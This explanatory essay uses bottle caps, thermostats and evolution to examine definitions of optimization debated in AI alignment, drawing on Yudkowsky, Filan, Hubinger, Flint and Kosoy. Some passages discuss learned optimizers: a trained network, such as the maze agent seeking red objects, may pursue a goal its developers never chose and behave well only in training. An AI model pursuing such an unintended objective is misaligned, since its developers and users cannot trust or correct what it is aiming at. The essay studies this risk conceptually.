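# Thermostats, bottle caps and evolution as puzzle cases for teaching what optimization is

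## What the puzzle cases are and why teachers use them

Researchers who study goal-directed systems use "optimization" to mean a process that pushes some state of affairs toward whatever ranks high on some ordering, and "optimizer" to mean a part of the world that does the pushing. Newcomers to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them, tend to already have a working sense of both words. Teachers use a few everyday cases to make them question it, asking whether a bottle cap optimizes for keeping water in the bottle, whether a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees, and whether evolution aims at anything.

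A newcomer might say that a bottle cap is not an optimizer, that a thermostat is one in a way, and that evolution is not. Each answer is reasonable, but giving reasons for them is harder. Suppose the bottle cap fails because nothing in it responds to what the water does. The thermostat then passes, since it measures the temperature and switches the heating when the reading is off. Someone might object that a thermostat only follows a fixed rule and never compares options. If an optimizer must try alternatives and keep the better ones, the thermostat fails. But evolution now counts, contrary to the newcomer's answer, because natural selection does this with every generation of organisms. To exclude evolution, one can require that the goal be represented somewhere in the system, perhaps as a number or a sentence. Evolution has no such representation, but the thermostat has one in the temperature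 set on its dial.

If optimization required a conscious mind, none of the three cases would count. Neither would a chess program that examines many thousands of moves and plays the best one it finds, even though it is a very clear example of optimizing. A definition broad enough to count anything that makes a good result more reliable would include the bottle cap, along with umbrellas and doorstops.

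The cases suit teaching partly because they are ordinary. Everyone knows what a bottle cap does and how it does it, so if a student is confused by one, the confusion must come from the concept of optimization rather than a gap in technical knowledge.

### The textbook sense, and how the word stretches

Mathematicians use "optimization" in a precise sense that avoids this trouble. In *Introduction to Convex Optimization*, Georgia Tech course notes updated in January 2026, Davenport and Romberg define an optimization problem by three components: variables that someone controls, an objective function f that assigns a number to each choice of variables, and a constraint set X of permissible choices. If smaller numbers are better, a solution is any choice x̂ in X for which f(x̂) ≤ f(x) for every x in X.

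Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, works through a small optimization problem, finding the square root of two. The candidates are the positive numbers, and the objective is f(x) = (x² − 2)², where smaller is better. The candidate 1 scores 1, 1.5 scores 0.0625, and 1.4 scores 0.0016. Only the square root of two scores zero. A short program can find it by starting at 1 and repeatedly taking a small step in whichever direction lowers the score. The slope of f at 1 is −4, so with Flint's step size of 0.001 the next estimate is 1.004, and the steps continue until the slope is almost zero, near 1.41421. Flint points out that, unusually, a person can overwrite the current estimate while the program runs and it will still arrive at the same answer.

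Anyone who reads the program can identify the objective, the candidates and the search, but these are harder to identify in physical things. In another of Flint's examples, engineers speak of optimizing a nail factory when they raise its output of nails relative to its costs. Flint sees an obvious connection between improving the factory and solving for x, and asks what exactly it is. The meaning of "optimizer" has also shifted. Davenport and Romberg use it for the answer to a problem, the x̂ that scores best, while alignment researchers use it for the thing that does the optimizing.

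People have also long described things as if they optimized. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, a set of lecture slides, list several such models: a person who maximizes expected utility, an organism that maximizes its reproductive success, a cell whose reaction rates maximize growth, and an electrical circuit whose currents minimize total power. They call all but the last "very crude models" but say that these often work very well. The circuit fits its objective best of the four, yet nobody supposes that the currents try out various routes and compare them. So a close match between a thing's behavior and some objective does not show that the thing is an optimizer, at least for anyone who thinks the word implies some sort of search.

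### Why alignment researchers want a definition

The definition of optimization matters because of how developers make modern AI systems. They choose an objective and a learning algorithm, which adjusts the internal numbers of a neural network until the network scores well. No one writes the finished network's procedure by hand. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, pointed out that such a network might itself be an optimizer, with an objective that its developers never chose.

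Their toy example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes. It earns a reward for reaching a door, and every door in training happens to be red. An agent that has learned to reach doors and an agent that has learned to reach red things will behave identically in these mazes and earn identical rewards. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the first agent will go to a door and the second to a red object. This failure is worrying because the second agent still navigates competently, but to the wrong place.

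Wider testing would help, and a single maze with a blue door would expose this particular agent. But the tester has to think of the color in advance, and for a system that acts in the real world, there is no obvious limit to what the tester would have to think of. Researchers would therefore like to examine a trained system and tell, before anyone runs it, whether it pursues a goal and which one. To do that, they need a definition of "optimizer" that refers to something they could look for inside the system. Hubinger and colleagues proposed defining an optimizer as a system that internally searches for options that score well on an explicit objective. But their main concern is a system that consistently pushes toward some unsafe end, and they said it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

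Dovetail, a research group that studies the mathematical foundations of agency, reports that the field has no accepted formal definition of optimization yet, and that people tend to feel they "know it when they see it". Its reference page, *Defining optimization*, separates the question of what makes a system an optimizer from the question of how to tell in practice whether a system is one. A definition could answer the first question and still be hopeless to apply to a network with billions of parameters.

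### Deconfusion

Alignment researchers call work on a concept in this condition "deconfusion". The term was popularized by a research update by Nate Soares (2018), *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that then worked mainly on the theory of AI alignment. Soares described the aim as being able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He gave the example of infinity. When he was ten, he wondered how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides, which gives 8 = 0. Soares thinks the best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused. By the age of twenty he could think about infinity coherently. He was not a better mathematician than they were, but he had learned better concepts that Georg Cantor and others had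 since worked out.

The example suggests that one person can do the hard conceptual work and pass the benefit on to many. It also sets a standard that the concept of optimization has not yet met. Soares wrote that if pressed to explain what he meant by "optimization", he would have to take care not to talk nonsense, and he took this as a sign that he was still confused. Work on the concept continues, and *Abram Demski*, a profile on the website of MATS, a training program for new alignment researchers, describes Demski's approach as primarily deconfusion research on concepts that include agency and optimization.

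Soares acknowledged that progress of this kind is hard to demonstrate. He expected most people outside MIRI to see its research as academic, and he granted that the case for it rested mostly on abstract arguments, with only weak support from concrete results. This is a real limitation, because researchers can't measure whether they have clarified a concept the way they can measure how much fuel an improved engine burns.

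Examples help people compare definitions of optimization. Suppose two people disagree about whether a thermostat optimizes. They could take it apart, record the temperature every second for a month, and agree about every reading and every wire. They would still disagree, because they mean different things by "optimize", and no further experiment would help. But they can state their definitions and see what each one implies about other cases, including cases they already agree on.

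### How a counterexample tests a definition

Philosophers have long worked this way, and they call it conceptual analysis. PhilPapers' *conceptual analysis* describes the ideal result as a set of conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient, meaning that everything that falls under the concept meets all of them, and anything that meets all of them falls under the concept. The standard test is to look for counterexamples, typically imaginary ones, which can show either that a condition isn't necessary or that the conditions together aren't sufficient.

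Under one proposed definition, a thing optimizes for an outcome if and only if the outcome is much more likely with the thing in place than without it. A bottle cap easily meets this condition. If it is not an optimizer, the definition is too broad. Daniel Filan, an alignment researcher, made the bottle cap example well known by using it in roughly this way.

The definition from Hubinger and colleagues requires an internal search and an explicit objective, so it excludes the bottle cap. But Abram Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, objected that this requirement also excludes much more powerful things, such as plants, which achieve complicated goals in complicated surroundings without any apparent search. If a plant ought to count as an optimizer, then search is not necessary for optimization and the definition leaves out too much. Philosophers call such a definition "too strong", as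 WritePhilosophy's student guide *Conceptual Analysis* explains.

Fixing one of these faults can cause the other. Adding a condition to exclude the bottle cap may also exclude the plant, and dropping a condition to readmit the plant may readmit the bottle cap. A teacher who has only one puzzle can show a student that a definition is wrong, but not whether a repair introduces the opposite error. To show that, the teacher needs some cases that should count as optimization and some that should not.

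One can also respond to a counterexample by keeping the definition and accepting the awkward verdict. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley from wherever it is released seems far too simple to be optimizing anything, yet most attempts at a definition would include it. Dovetail's researchers say they tend to "bite this bullet" and count such systems, but their real interest is in the narrower class of agents. Another response is to reject the question. Flint prefers to ask whether a whole physical system is optimizing, and argues that in many systems no single part is responsible for the optimization.

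Which reply is best depends largely on how sure people are about the case. Hardly anyone would call a bottle cap an optimizer, so a definition that includes it has a problem. People disagree about thermostats, so how a definition classifies them does little to refute it, though it does show what its author cares about. Both are borderline cases in that either people's intuitions or the rival definitions differ on them. Demski denied that there was "one true distinction" to find, and recommended studying the various distinctions separately and asking what each implies for safety. On that view, a puzzle case is still useful because it shows which distinction a speaker is relying on.

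### What each case lacks

Flint's square-root program meets every requirement for an optimizer proposed so far, except having a mind. It reaches its result reliably, recovers from interference, tries candidate solutions and contains a written objective. Each of the three puzzle cases lacks at least one of these features.

| Case | Makes an outcome reliable | Corrects deviations | Tries alternatives | Contains a written objective |
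|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root program | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evolution | Yes, roughly | Yes, over generations | Yes | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, the temperature setting |
| Bottle cap | Yes | No | No | No |

A bottle cap secures an outcome with no process behind it. A thermostat corrects errors without searching, while evolution searches without a written goal. This arrangement is the report's own. Of the researchers named above, Demski comes closest to it, with a list that runs from bottle caps through thermostats, plants and guided missiles to chess programs, but he asks at what point a thing begins to resemble an agent.

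Some of the entries are open to argument. It is doubtful that evolution "corrects" anything if correction requires a standard to correct toward, and Demski notes that we can imagine thermostat-like devices in which no single part represents the target. The thermostat and evolution each differ from the program in one column, while the bottle cap differs in three. A student who accepts the program but rejects the thermostat has therefore probably found that search matters to them, but if they reject the bottle cap, any of the three differences could be the reason.

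## The bottle cap: good outcomes with no process behind them

The bottle cap is a problem for definitions of optimization based only on results. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, proposed a well-known measure of this kind for the strength of an optimization process.

His measure requires a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worse to better, and some way to say how large a set of outcomes is. If the number of outcomes is finite, one can simply count them. Take the outcome that the process achieved, collect every outcome that ranks at least as high, and divide the size of that collection by the size of the whole space. The result, P, is the chance that a random draw would do at least as well. Then:

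optimization power in bits = log₂(1/P)

If one random draw in eight would do as well, the score is 3 bits, and each further halving of that probability adds another bit. *Optimization*, a reference page on LessWrong, the web forum that hosts Yudkowsky's post, gives 19.9 bits to a solution that would take a million random tries to match. When a process achieves two independent results, their probabilities multiply, so the logarithm lets us add their scores.

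### How a bottle cap scores 100 bits

Suppose a bottle contains 100 molecules of water, and if it were left open, each molecule would have an even chance of still being there tomorrow. Outcomes with more molecules inside rank higher. The chance that all 100 would stay is (1/2)¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Someone screws on a cap, and the next day all 100 molecules are inside. The score is log₂(2¹⁰⁰) = 100 bits.

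A cap that lets one molecule escape scores almost as high. Of the 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely ways for the molecules to end up inside or outside, 101 leave at least 99 inside, so the score is 100 − log₂(101), or 93.3 bits. An open bottle that ends up with 50 molecules scores 0.9 bits, because the chance of keeping 50 or more is 54 percent. A glass of water holds roughly 8 × 10²⁴ molecules, and on the same assumptions a cap that kept them all in would score that many bits. By comparison, the one-in-a-million solution, which might have taken a person years to find, scored 20 bits.

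The figure depends on what the random draw represents. Yudkowsky's original version compares the outcome with the whole space of possible outcomes. A summary that a LessWrong user later posted, *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power*, is based instead on how improbable the result would be "if that process were not present". The two versions agree in the example because an even chance for each molecule makes all arrangements equally likely. If each molecule had a 90 percent chance of staying in the open bottle, counting arrangements would still give 100 bits, but comparing the capped bottle with an open one would give only 15.2. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several proposed measures, handles this with a "default distribution", which assigns probabilities to what would happen if nobody acted, or if someone took a standard action. Anyone who uses the measure has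 to choose that default, and the cap gets a high score under any default in which the water would probably escape.

Yudkowsky introduced his measure for cases in which an observer already believes that something is a powerful intelligence and knows something about its preferences. The measure then shows how small a target that intelligence has hit, so it would be unfair to say that he mistook bottle caps for minds. The cap has no preference ordering of its own, and in the example the ordering comes from whoever wants the water. The mistake is to use a high score as evidence that a thing is an optimizer.

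### Filan's two counterexamples

In 2018 Filan argued against definitions that do this. He wanted one that a programmer could check against a program's source code, and he thought a common approach would fail. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, he later restated that approach as the claim that a system S optimizes for a goal G if and only if G has a higher value than it would if S did not exist or had its parts scrambled at random. He thought definitions by Yudkowsky and another researcher, Caspar Oesterheld, took this approach.

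The cap, an example that Filan credits to Demski, satisfies the condition. Without it, the water in the bottle would evaporate or spill, and a cap with its atoms in random positions would work no better than no cap. But Filan holds that the cap is only a rigid object, designed by somebody who wanted the water to stay in.

He did not find this counterexample fully convincing, because Yudkowsky had a reply. Yudkowsky thinks it makes sense to call something an optimizer only when that is the simplest good description of it. Describing a cap as a rigid object of a certain shape is enough to predict everything it will do, and adding that it aims to keep water in the bottle doesn't improve the predictions. So on this view the cap isn't an optimizer, whatever its score in bits.

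Filan was uneasy about this reply. Some systems pursue a goal imperfectly and in complicated ways, yet anyone with their source code can easily predict their behavior by computing it step by step, without mentioning a goal. He thought such systems should surely still count as optimizers. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* had noticed a similar problem. Programmers had recently written a program that provably plays checkers perfectly from the opening position. If a problem that a simple procedure can solve requires no optimization, then playing checkers had just stopped requiring any. It seems wrong that a program could stop being an optimizer because people came to understand it.

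Filan therefore looked for a counterexample that was too complicated for the reply to apply, and he chose his own liver. A liver, unlike a cap, has no short mechanical description. Without a working liver he would die, or at least be unable to earn anything, and his bank balance would be much lower. If the chance of earning his salary without one is one in a thousand, the liver scores about 10 bits for the salary. Filan added that, given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to think of a change in his liver's behavior that would make him much richer. So the liver is close to the best possible one for his bank balance, and assuming that it maximizes the balance would predict its behavior fairly well. Yet it is absurd to say that a liver optimizes a bank balance. It breaks down toxins, makes proteins and produces chemicals for digestion.

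The liver is a better counterexample than the cap, but it does not completely defeat the appeal to simplicity. A physiologist might well say that the ordinary account of what a liver does is simple and predicts the liver's behavior better than any theory about money. For someone who knows no physiology, "it keeps the person healthy" is simpler still. Both descriptions are better than the one about the bank balance. But the best description then depends on what the observer knows, whereas Filan wanted to find out something about the liver itself.

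Some of Filan's readers suggested a different repair. The cap and the liver both came from processes that did optimize, a designer's work and natural selection, so perhaps a large difference in outcomes shows only that a thing is "downstream" of an optimizer. Filan agreed that the origin matters but replied that this definition would also fail. There would be far fewer Holiday Inns without the Earth's crust, but that doesn't mean the crust came from something that was optimizing for Holiday Inns. One reader then added the condition that the optimizer must have caused the thing, which rules out the crust but not the liver, if natural selection counts as an optimizer. Filan described natural selection as favoring organisms that reproduce a lot, which he thought had much to do with the money in his bank account. Whether the liver is downstream of an optimizer of reproduction or of income therefore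 depends on what natural selection was optimizing for, and answering that already requires a definition of optimization.

### An optimizer whose absence would do no harm

The cap and the liver make a difference to an outcome without optimizing for it. Filan later realized that something can also optimize for an outcome without making a difference to it, and he adapted a type of example from debates about free will. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt devised it to attack the principle that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. In Filan's version, from *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Alice decides to shoot Bob and shoots him. She does not know that a neuroscientist has put a chip in her brain that would have forced her to shoot if she had decided against it. The chip never activates. Alice could not have avoided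 shooting Bob, but she still seems responsible because she made the decision herself.

Filan's example of an optimizer is himself playing the board game Go. He imagines what would happen after various moves and chooses those that make him more likely to win, so he is clearly optimizing for a win. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him. If Filan started to play very badly, died, or vanished, Shin would take over and play better than Filan had. Filan's side would therefore be more likely to win without him.

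The definition does badly here, as some invented numbers show. Suppose Filan would win 60 percent of such games and Shin 99 percent. If Filan wins, the outcome had a 99 percent chance of happening without him, so his score is about 0.01 bits. If he loses, and an observer assumes that losing was his goal, his score is log₂(1/0.01), or about 6.6 bits. The definition therefore rates his win as very weak optimization, and his loss as fairly strong optimization for losing.

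One reader disputed the example. If Filan cared above all about his side winning, the reader argued, then playing on instead of handing the game to Shin really was a failure to optimize for that. And if he wanted to win by himself, or to enjoy the game, Shin's presence makes no difference to how well he did. This would be a good answer if Filan knew Shin was standing behind him. The reader conceded that it runs into difficulty when the agent is mistaken, and gave an example. A woman has spent her life in a room with a button. Everyone has given her excellent evidence that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, but it actually destroys them. She likes paintings and presses it often. Judged by results, she is trying to destroy paintings. An observer has to consider her beliefs to work out what she is trying to do, and comparing the world with and without her will not reveal them. Filan stipulated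 that he did not know about Shin, so the objection does not refute his counterexample.

The cap and the liver show that making a difference is not sufficient for optimizing, and the Go player shows that it is not necessary. Changing the threshold could not fix both problems. Raising the number of bits a system must score would exclude more Go players and still count the cap as an optimizer.

### Looking inside for a search

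Filan did not have a better definition in 2018, but he suspected that one would have to refer to a system's internal workings. He considered gradient ascent, which repeatedly steps in whichever direction raises a score, to be optimization because he could see from the procedure that each step improves the score a little.

Hubinger and colleagues used the bottle cap to explain why they define an optimizer by the algorithm it physically runs. They wrote that it is a mistake to infer that something is an optimizer because its behavior maximizes some objective. A cap runs no algorithm, so it lacks the internal search and the explicitly represented objective that their definition requires. The search took place earlier, when a person considered various tools for holding water in a bottle and chose the cap. Hubinger and colleagues use "purpose" for what a designer or a training process selected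 a system to do, and reserve "goal" for what the system itself searches for.

The distinction matters more for neural networks, because both possibilities are realistic for them. Training reduces the errors of an image classifier, but the classifier does not generally search for anything when it labels a photograph of a dog. The paper contrasts this with TreeQN, a network deliberately designed to search through a tree of imagined future states before it estimates how good an action is. Hubinger and colleagues pointed to experiments in which networks had learned optimization procedures from training alone, and concluded that a network might develop such a search without anyone intending it.

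This definition also classifies Filan's other cases correctly. A liver is not optimizing a bank balance, because it does not compare ways of raising one. The Go player is optimizing because he compares moves, and he would do so whether or not a champion was standing behind him.

Hubinger and colleagues also explained why it is tempting to ascribe a goal to a bottle cap. They define a system's "behavioral objective" as the objective a perfect observer would infer from its behavior alone, and arguably everything has one, even a brick. But the objective that best fits a bottle cap may be trivial, giving 1 if the cap does exactly what it in fact does and 0 otherwise. The cap always gets a perfect score on this objective, but knowing that doesn't help anyone predict its behavior. The more natural suggestion, that the cap's objective is to keep the water in, fits worse, because a system with that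 objective and some ability to act on it would respond if someone drilled a hole in the bottle.

Dovetail's *Defining optimization* lists the same trick among its difficult cases. Whatever a system does, one can claim that this exact outcome was its target. The group does not consider this a serious threat to its definitions, though it thinks a good account should clear it up.

Filan later questioned Hubinger about the definition on his podcast, AXRP. He said that training selects networks mostly for how they behave, and that researchers could say very little about what goes on inside them. He asked whether it would therefore be easier to predict which networks behave like optimizers than which ones contain a search. Hubinger replied that behavior in training cannot settle the question that worries him. A network that searches for actions that serve an objective and one that relies on rules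 of thumb could behave identically throughout training but differently in a new situation, like the two maze agents. Which one training produces depends on which internal structures it tends to favor, for example simpler ones. A researcher therefore has to know what an optimizer looks like inside to estimate how likely training is to produce one. Hubinger said that behavioral definitions make this estimate very hard, but he did not claim that they are wrong.

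His answer justifies using the internal-search definition for a particular purpose. It does not show that people mean search when they say "optimization", and a researcher with a different purpose might reasonably choose another definition.

### Looking for recovery after a disturbance

One of Filan's readers imagined a superintelligent bottle cap, dedicated to staying on its bottle, with arms and manufacturing equipment. No human could expect to get it off. If left alone, this cap and an ordinary one would both stay in place, and they would behave differently only when someone interfered. The reader proposed that a genuine optimizer achieves its outcome in a much wider range of circumstances, including hostile ones.

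Flint bases his definition on a similar idea in *The ground of optimization*. He treats whatever does the optimizing and whatever it acts on as one physical system, and asks how that system changes over time. An optimizing system tends to move toward a small set of states, the target configuration set, from any starting point in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and it keeps doing so after a disturbance.

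In the square-root program, the target set contains a single value of the current estimate, and the basin contains all the values from which the program will reach it. Flint says the starting value can be any number, but that is too broad for a step size of 0.001. If someone overwrites the estimate with 10, the program recovers. If they overwrite it with 100, the slope is so steep that the next estimate is about −3,899, and the estimates then grow in magnitude without limit. Flint emphasizes that every optimizing system's basin has limits, and says that a system "dies" when a disturbance pushes it outside them.

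The cap fails Flint's test. The possible states are the arrangements of water molecules inside and outside the bottle. Flint takes the basin to be the arrangements with all the water inside, since a capped bottle ends up with all the water inside only if it starts that way. But this is also the target set, and a target set has to be smaller than its basin. If someone takes a molecule out, nothing brings it back. If someone caps the bottle when only 60 of the 100 molecules are left, 60 will stay. A cap preserves an arrangement but never moves the water toward a better one. Flint compares it to a rock on a beach, which holds together without tending toward anything.

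In reply to a reader, Flint suggested that the degree of optimization depends on how small the target set is compared with the basin. For a bottle cap the two are equal, so their ratio is 1. If we express that ratio in bits, as Yudkowsky did with his probabilities, the result is log₂(1), or zero bits instead of 100.

Another reader objected that the result depended on Flint's choice of basin. Imagine a bottle in a sealed room, with a special cap that lets water molecules in but not out. Molecules that bounce around the room would eventually hit the cap and pass through, until all of them were in the bottle. That system would deserve to count as an optimizing system, but someone who defined the basin as narrowly as Flint did would miss it. The reader recommended starting with a large set of states and letting the system's behavior decide. The advice is sound, and it leaves the verdict on ordinary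 caps unchanged, since a molecule outside an ordinary cap stays outside. (A one-way cap could not work without a source of power. If it did, it would violate the second law of thermodynamics.)

Flint takes a more radical view of the liver example. He agrees that the person and the economy in which they earn money form an optimizing system, because the person can overcome many obstacles to a higher bank balance. The person needs their liver to do this. But Flint denies that we can generally say whether a particular part of a system is the one doing the optimizing. When a planet orbits a star, it makes no sense to ask which of them is the "engine of orbiting". A car cannot move without its fuel pump, but we learn little by asking whether the pump is the true engine of locomotion. He therefore prefers to ask about whole systems.

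Filan objected in the comments that this did not quite answer his question. He had asked what the liver optimizes for, and Flint had answered which part of the system does the optimizing. Filan was happy to call the liver an optimizer, since it performs its tasks reliably and helps keep the body stable, but he denied that it optimizes *income*. Flint's definition can get closer to Filan's answer if we draw the boundary of the system differently. A liver and the blood flowing through it tend to return to a normal chemical state after a disturbance, within limits, but a liver and a bank account, without the rest of the person, have no tendency to return to a high balance. The definition does not specify where to draw the boundary, so the user has to decide that first.

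Filan thought that Flint's definition gave the right result for the Go player, though perhaps only against a weaker opponent, since a player who usually loses does not move the game toward a win. The definition applies to the whole system of players and board. Shin's presence makes that system more robust, because it will now reach a win even if someone removes Filan. So the same backup that made Filan's contribution vanish under the old definition strengthens the case that the system is optimizing under Flint's. But Flint's definition, unlike the old one, does not measure how much of the optimization is Filan's.

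### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Flint does not draw a sharp line between weak and strong optimizing systems, and he describes three ways in which they differ.

*Robustness* concerns how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large they can be. A ball in a valley will roll to the bottom from any point on the slopes, even if someone nudges it on the way, but it cannot get past a barrier. A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom would lift it over the barrier. Flint counts the ball alone as a weak optimizing system and the ball with the robot as a stronger one, with a continuous range in between.

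*Duality* is the extent to which one can divide a system into a part that optimizes and a part that it acts on. The division is obvious when a robot moves a vase around a room. The two parts also respond differently to disturbance. Someone can move the vase almost anywhere and the robot will fetch it, but cutting one wire in the robot may stop everything. Adding a robot therefore makes a system robust in some respects and fragile in others, while a ball in a bare valley has no such fragile part. Flint accepted a reader's point that this contrast is an unreliable sign of an AI system, because a well-designed one might keep working after it loses a server, and ideally even after small errors appear in its own code.

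A system has *retargetability* if a tiny change can give it a different target that it reaches just as well. Reversing one sign in the robot's code might make it carry the ball to the highest point of the valley instead of the lowest, and it would overcome barriers just as well. No tiny change to a ball will make it roll to a different place. Someone would have to reshape the valley.

Retargetability may be the most useful of the three for thinking about AI. The ball and the robot both reach the bottom, and an observer who measured only how improbable the result was could not tell them apart. But a change too small to see could give the robot a completely different goal. Flint suggests that such changes may point to something like the concept of an agent, because they let people match a system's target to their own. They can also make the target go wrong while the system stays competent,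 as with the maze agent that learned to look for red objects.

### Objections to Flint's definition

LessWrong's users reassess older posts in an annual review. The organizers of the 2020 Review awarded a $200 prize to Vanessa Kosoy, who researches mathematical theories of agents, for her review of Flint's essay. Kosoy called the definition a useful perspective but made several criticisms.

One criticism of Flint's definition is that it isn't new. In dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how states change over time, an attractor is a set of states that a system tends to evolve toward from many starting points and stays close to after a small disturbance. Flint acknowledged that this is more or less his target set. Kosoy added that his phrase about disturbances is redundant, because the system reaches the target from any point in its basin, including wherever a disturbance within the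 basin leaves it. She also corrected his suggestion that the theory might not cover systems that settle down in some respects but not others, saying that this was completely standard. None of this makes the definition wrong. If anything, it gives researchers a large body of existing mathematics to use. But the essay's value then has to come from what the definition helps people understand, which Kosoy thought Flint had oversold.

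Her main objection was that the definition is too broad to be a guide to the dangers of AI. If those dangers are "optimization risks" in Flint's sense, so are pandemics, since bacteria tend toward infecting more hosts, and runaway global warming. So is vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which a bubble of more stable empty space would form and expand, destroying everything in its path. All these processes head in one direction and resist interference, but preventing a pandemic has little in common with preventing an AI system from pursuing the wrong goal.

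In Kosoy's view, they lack learning. She summarized the idea as "agency = optimization + learning". An agent can steer many different worlds toward an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Suppose one robot has the coordinates of the bottom of a particular valley in its memory, and another can find the lowest point of any valley it is put in. In the first robot's home valley, both will bring the ball to the bottom, and both will lift it over barriers. Kosoy would say the most important difference between them is that only the second has to learn what its surroundings are like.

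One could answer that Flint's framework has room for this, since a change of valley is just another disturbance and the second robot is more robust to it. A reader of the essay had suggested something similar. An object solves a task if adding it to the task's surroundings turns them into an optimizing system for the desired result, and the more numerous and varied the tasks it can solve, the more generally intelligent it is. Flint liked the proposal, though the reader noted that it has some odd results. For example, an accounting program solves the task of producing correct accounts, because an accountant who has the program will reliably produce them. But the proposal shows that Kosoy's criticism applies mainly to using Flint's definition by itself to describe dangerous AI. Flint had not claimed that the definition described agents. When a reader asked whether a large black hole makes its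 galaxy an optimizing system, he agreed that it does, and said this was why the definition was not yet a good account of agency.

Flint's division of states into targets and non-targets is another weakness. Kosoy thinks it more natural for agents to rank states on a continuous scale. Some goals have no final state. A person who wants to travel as fast as possible will always prefer to go faster, and Flint himself noticed that a bank balance has no upper limit. He hesitated to replace the target set with a ranking because, for any system, one can invent a ranking on which it moves upward. During the discussion, he came to think that a ranking might work if researchers could also measure how tightly the system's behavior is constrained, so that a ranking on which all states are equal would not count.

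The open bottle shows why the relative size of the target set matters so much to Flint. If molecules can pass freely in and out, and each is equally likely to be on either side, then from any starting point the bottle will tend toward having between 40 and 60 of its 100 molecules inside. If someone puts them all back in, it will return to that range, so unlike the capped bottle, it recovers from disturbances. It hardly counts as optimizing only because about 96 percent of all arrangements fall within the range, which makes the degree of optimization about 0.05 bits. Flint applies the same reasoning to the universe as a whole. It tends toward disorder, but nearly all of its possible states are disordered.

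The size of a set, however, depends on which variables one counts. A program that repeatedly sets a 100-bit variable to zero has 2¹⁰⁰ possible starting states and one target, so it scores 100 bits, the same as the bottle cap on Yudkowsky's measure. A longer variable would raise the score. A reader who raised this problem doubted that the score captured any intuitive sense of how hard an optimization problem is. Another pointed out that a metal bar tends toward an even temperature from almost any starting pattern of hot and cold. Flint's definition doesn't specify which variables matter, so it excludes the bottle cap but still admits other systems that are just as simple.

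### What each repair costs

Unlike Yudkowsky's measure, the definition from Hubinger and colleagues doesn't distinguish strong optimization from weak. It counts a program that compares two options and picks the better one as an optimizer, however little the program achieves, but excludes a plant, which they describe as merely following rules of thumb that evolution selected. This is a strange result if the reason for studying optimizers is that they can have large effects on the world. The definition also replaces the difficulty of saying what an optimizer is with the difficulty of saying what counts as "search" and "explicitly represented". A bottle cap clearly contains no search, but to identify one in a large neural network, someone would have to know what pattern of numbers amounts to a search. Filan's question on AXRP was partly about how little anyone knew about that.

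An advantage of Flint's definition is that it doesn't require looking inside the system or imagining the world without it. It compares the system only with itself, from different starting points. The older approach required deciding what would replace the thing being removed. That is easy for a bottle cap but harder for a liver, because a person with an empty space where the liver was is an odd baseline.

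In exchange he gives up the notion of an optimizer, which offers a convenient way to assign responsibility. Developers deciding whether to release a network learn only that the network, its users and its surroundings together tend toward some result. They could ask whether adding the network to a given environment creates that tendency, but they would have to choose the environments, and the maze agent example shows how easy it is to leave out the one that matters.

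Flint's definition also moves away from Filan's goal of telling from a program's code, before running it, whether it is an optimizer. Someone can work out the basin of attraction on paper for a ball in a valley or a short program, but nobody can for most AI systems. The obvious alternative is to run the system, interfere with it and see whether it gets back on course.

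## The thermostat: correcting errors without searching

Unlike a bottle cap, a thermostat responds to what it controls. A simple one turns the heater on when the room is colder than the dial setting and off when the room is warmer. The temperature affects the heater, which affects the temperature, an arrangement engineers call a feedback loop. Anyone who rejected the bottle cap as an optimizer because it does nothing about a leak now has to decide whether feedback without search counts as optimization.

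### A thermostat with numbers

Suppose the dial is at 20 degrees and it is 5 degrees outside. Every hour the room loses 10 percent of the gap between its own temperature and the temperature outside, and the heater adds 3 degrees if it is on. The thermostat checks the room once an hour, so:

next temperature = current temperature − 0.1 × (current temperature − 5) + 3 if the heater is on

A room that starts at 10 degrees loses 0.5 and gains 3, reaching 12.5. The next readings are 14.8, 16.8, 18.6 and 20.2. The heater then goes off, and an hour later the room is at 18.7. Eventually the readings alternate between 19.2 and 20.8. A room that starts at 30 degrees cools with the heater off and ends up in the same cycle. A real thermostat checks far more often, so its swings are smaller. In Flint's terms, the basin of attraction contains every starting temperature, and the target set is a band less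 than two degrees wide.

The system also adjusts to changes it doesn't measure. If the temperature outside falls to −5, a room at 20 degrees loses 2.5 degrees an hour instead of 1.5, and the thermostat keeps the heater on about five-sixths of the time instead of half. But the heater can replace only 3 degrees an hour, so the room can't stay at 20 if it is colder than −10 outside.

An open window can push the system past the same limit. Suppose it makes the room lose 30 percent of the gap every hour. At 20 degrees, the room loses 4.5 degrees an hour and the heater adds only 3, so the room cools until the gap is 10 degrees and the loss is also 3 degrees an hour. The room settles at 15 degrees with the heater constantly on, and returns to 20 after someone shuts the window.

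A wiring mistake does more damage. Suppose an installer replaces the heater with a cooling unit that removes 3 degrees an hour, and connects it to the same wires. At 19 degrees the thermostat turns the unit on, and an hour later the room is at 14.6. That is still below 20, so the unit stays on. After a day the room is at about −21.5 and heading for −25, where heat leaks in from outside as fast as the unit removes it. With the thermostat unplugged, the room would have settled at 5 degrees.

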